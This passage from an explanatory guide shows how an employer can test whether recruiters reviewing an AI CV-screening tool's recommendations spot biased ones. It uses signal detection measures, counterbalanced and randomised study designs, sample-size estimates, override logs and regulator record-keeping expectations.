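The result is only as reliable as the panel's answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) that some cases have no agreed answer because definitions of fairness conflict. The panel can leave out cases on which its members disagree, but this makes the test easier than the real work. The test also covers only bias that is visible in a single file, not a gap in recommendation rates.

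### Telling skill from suspicion

The test must count both hits, the biased recommendations that recruiters flag, and false alarms, the sound recommendations they flag by mistake, because a recruiter who objects to everything will catch every biased recommendation. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing the detection of unfair outputs with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence.

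Signal detection theory assumes that each case looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Biased cases look more suspicious on average than unbiased ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags any case that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can't tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the reviewer needs strong evidence before flagging a case, and a negative c means they flag cases readily.

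Both figures come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. (It has no value for 0% or 100%, so testers usually count half a case instead of none, or 19.5 cases instead of 20.)

Suppose each recruiter judges 20 biased and 20 sound cases before the course, and another 40 afterwards. A typical recruiter gets these results:

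| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Biased cases flagged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound cases flagged | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Correct judgements | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.253 − (−0.842) = 0.59 | 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51 |
| Threshold (c) | −½ × (−0.253 − 0.842) = 0.55 | −½ × (0.253 − 0.253) = 0 |

The recruiters became more suspicious of every recommendation but no better at telling biased ones from sound ones. If the employer had planted only biased cases, it would have seen the hit rate rise from 40% to 60% and concluded that the course had worked. For comparison, readers in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) had an average d′ of 1.08 when they looked for biased wording. Someone with that score who leaned toward neither answer would flag about 71% of biased cases and 29%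 of sound ones.

More suspicion can still be useful. In the CV example, the tool rejects 548 people, 84 of whom are qualified. If recruiters flagged these rejections at the rates in the table, about 17 more qualified people would get a second reading after the course, along with 93 more unqualified ones. At six minutes each, the extra readings would take 11 hours. An employer might well accept that, but it could get the same result without a course by telling recruiters to flag more cases.

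### Making the comparison fair

Training can fail by making people more suspicious without making them more accurate. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it themselves. Early studies reported that people trusted fake headlines less after playing. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the available data. In all but two cases, the reanalysis found that the game made people more sceptical of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false.

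One of the two exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, which used one set of headlines for everyone before the game and another set for everyone afterwards. The second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor general scepticism changed significantly.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, also swapped the sets, and their training did improve skill. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on telling AI-generated pictures from photographs, using 57 example pictures and warning against relying on any single clue. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes, so the lesson had not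 simply made them more suspicious. A similar approach might work for biased recommendations, although a picture can contain visible mistakes, such as a badly drawn hand, that a CV does not.

Swapping the sets doesn't rule out practice as the cause, because every analyst had already worked through 40 pictures before the second test. An employer can account for practice by choosing half of its recruiters at random to take the course first, while the others take both tests before their own training. The comparison group also helps when the tests vary in difficulty. In the phishing study, some fake emails fooled 1% to 2% of staff and others more than 30%, a much bigger difference than any effect of training. The comparison is less reliable if trained recruiters tell their colleagues what they learned.

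Small tests are unreliable too. If one recruiter judges 20 cases of each kind per test, chance alone could shift the measured change in d′ by about 1.15 in either direction. With ten such recruiters the margin is still about 0.36, so the fall from 0.59 to 0.51 is no evidence that the course did harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ of 0.3, an employer would need roughly 600 judgements of biased cases and 600 of sound ones, both before and after the course. Each of ten recruiters would then judge 120 cases per test, which would take 12 hours at six minutes a case. A comparison group would increase the number further. Spreading the cases over several weeks of normal work is more practical.

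If most planted cases are biased, recruiters may start to expect bias everywhere. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game's effect depended on the mix of true and false items. An even split of biased and unbiased cases gives the most information per case, but biased cases are probably rarer in real work, and recruiters may use a different threshold there for calling a case biased. Mixing the planted cases with many ordinary ones reduces this problem.

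### Testing on the screen that recruiters use

The way a system presents its advice can also move the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in Britain to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help. Others saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time, either alone or with more information. Another group could explore the evidence for and against the theme but got no recommendation.

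Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI help. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift.

People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge had no effect on their threshold. Teaching recruiters more about the job may therefore help them recognise unfair rejections, but the screen could still change how much evidence they need before they object. The participants were laypeople solving 20 puzzles each, so the study is only weak evidence about experts at work. Still, an employer should test recruiters on the screen they actually use, because a paper exercise would miss any such shift.

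If sensitivity is low, more training may not raise it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces and too little time among the reasons people fail to detect a system's problems.

### Checking real decisions

Records of real decisions show whether recruiters do in practice what they were able to do on planted cases. The most useful record is the override log, which lists each time a recruiter departed from the recommendation and why. An overall rate of agreement is harder to interpret. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reason to trust the system, or they may not have been thinking for themselves.

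The analyst should count overturned rejections separately from overturned recommendations, because reviewers may look properly only at the high-scoring candidates, as the ICO found. The analyst should also compare override rates between groups, but the rates need not be equal. In the CV example, the tool wrongly makes 60 of its 300 rejections in group A and 24 of its 248 in group B. A perfect recruiter would therefore overturn 20% of the rejections in group A and about 10% in group B.

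A panel can check which decisions were right by rereading a random sample of the files without seeing the recommendation or the recruiter's decision. If it rereads 200 recommended rejections that recruiters had accepted and finds that 10% were wrong, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%.

The employer can also compare the gap between the groups before and after review, and check whether review narrows it more once the recruiters have been trained. This result matters most to applicants, but it takes the most data. About 268 applications from each group are enough to see a gap of 12 percentage points, but showing that training had halved the gap would take about 2,100 from each group before the course and the same number after it. The gap can also shrink for reasons other than better decisions, for example because recruiters now reject qualified people from group A more often, or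 because different people applied. The panel's rereading helps with the first problem. Comparing trained and untrained recruiters over the same months, with applications assigned at random, deals with the second.

The employer should test recruiters again after about six months, since a gain straight after the course may fade. The test needs new planted cases, because recruiters may remember the old ones. The employer should compare only people who took both tests, since the average could otherwise rise just because weaker recruiters left. If the provider has updated the tool in the meantime, some of the planted mistakes may no longer resemble those the tool makes.

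### Records to keep

A regulator may also ask to see much of this. In its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to keep a log of overrides with reasons, and a written test plan that gives the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. It also expects them to report the results to senior management and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* adds that the ICO expects monthly bias reviews from organisations that automate recruitment decisions. A small employer's monthly figures will vary a lot by chance, so it should also keep a running total.

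No regulator has set a pass mark for reviewers, and the EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement after the fact. An employer can guard against this by defining success in writing before the course, for example as a rise in d′ of at least 0.3 that lasts at least six months, with no increase in false alarms.
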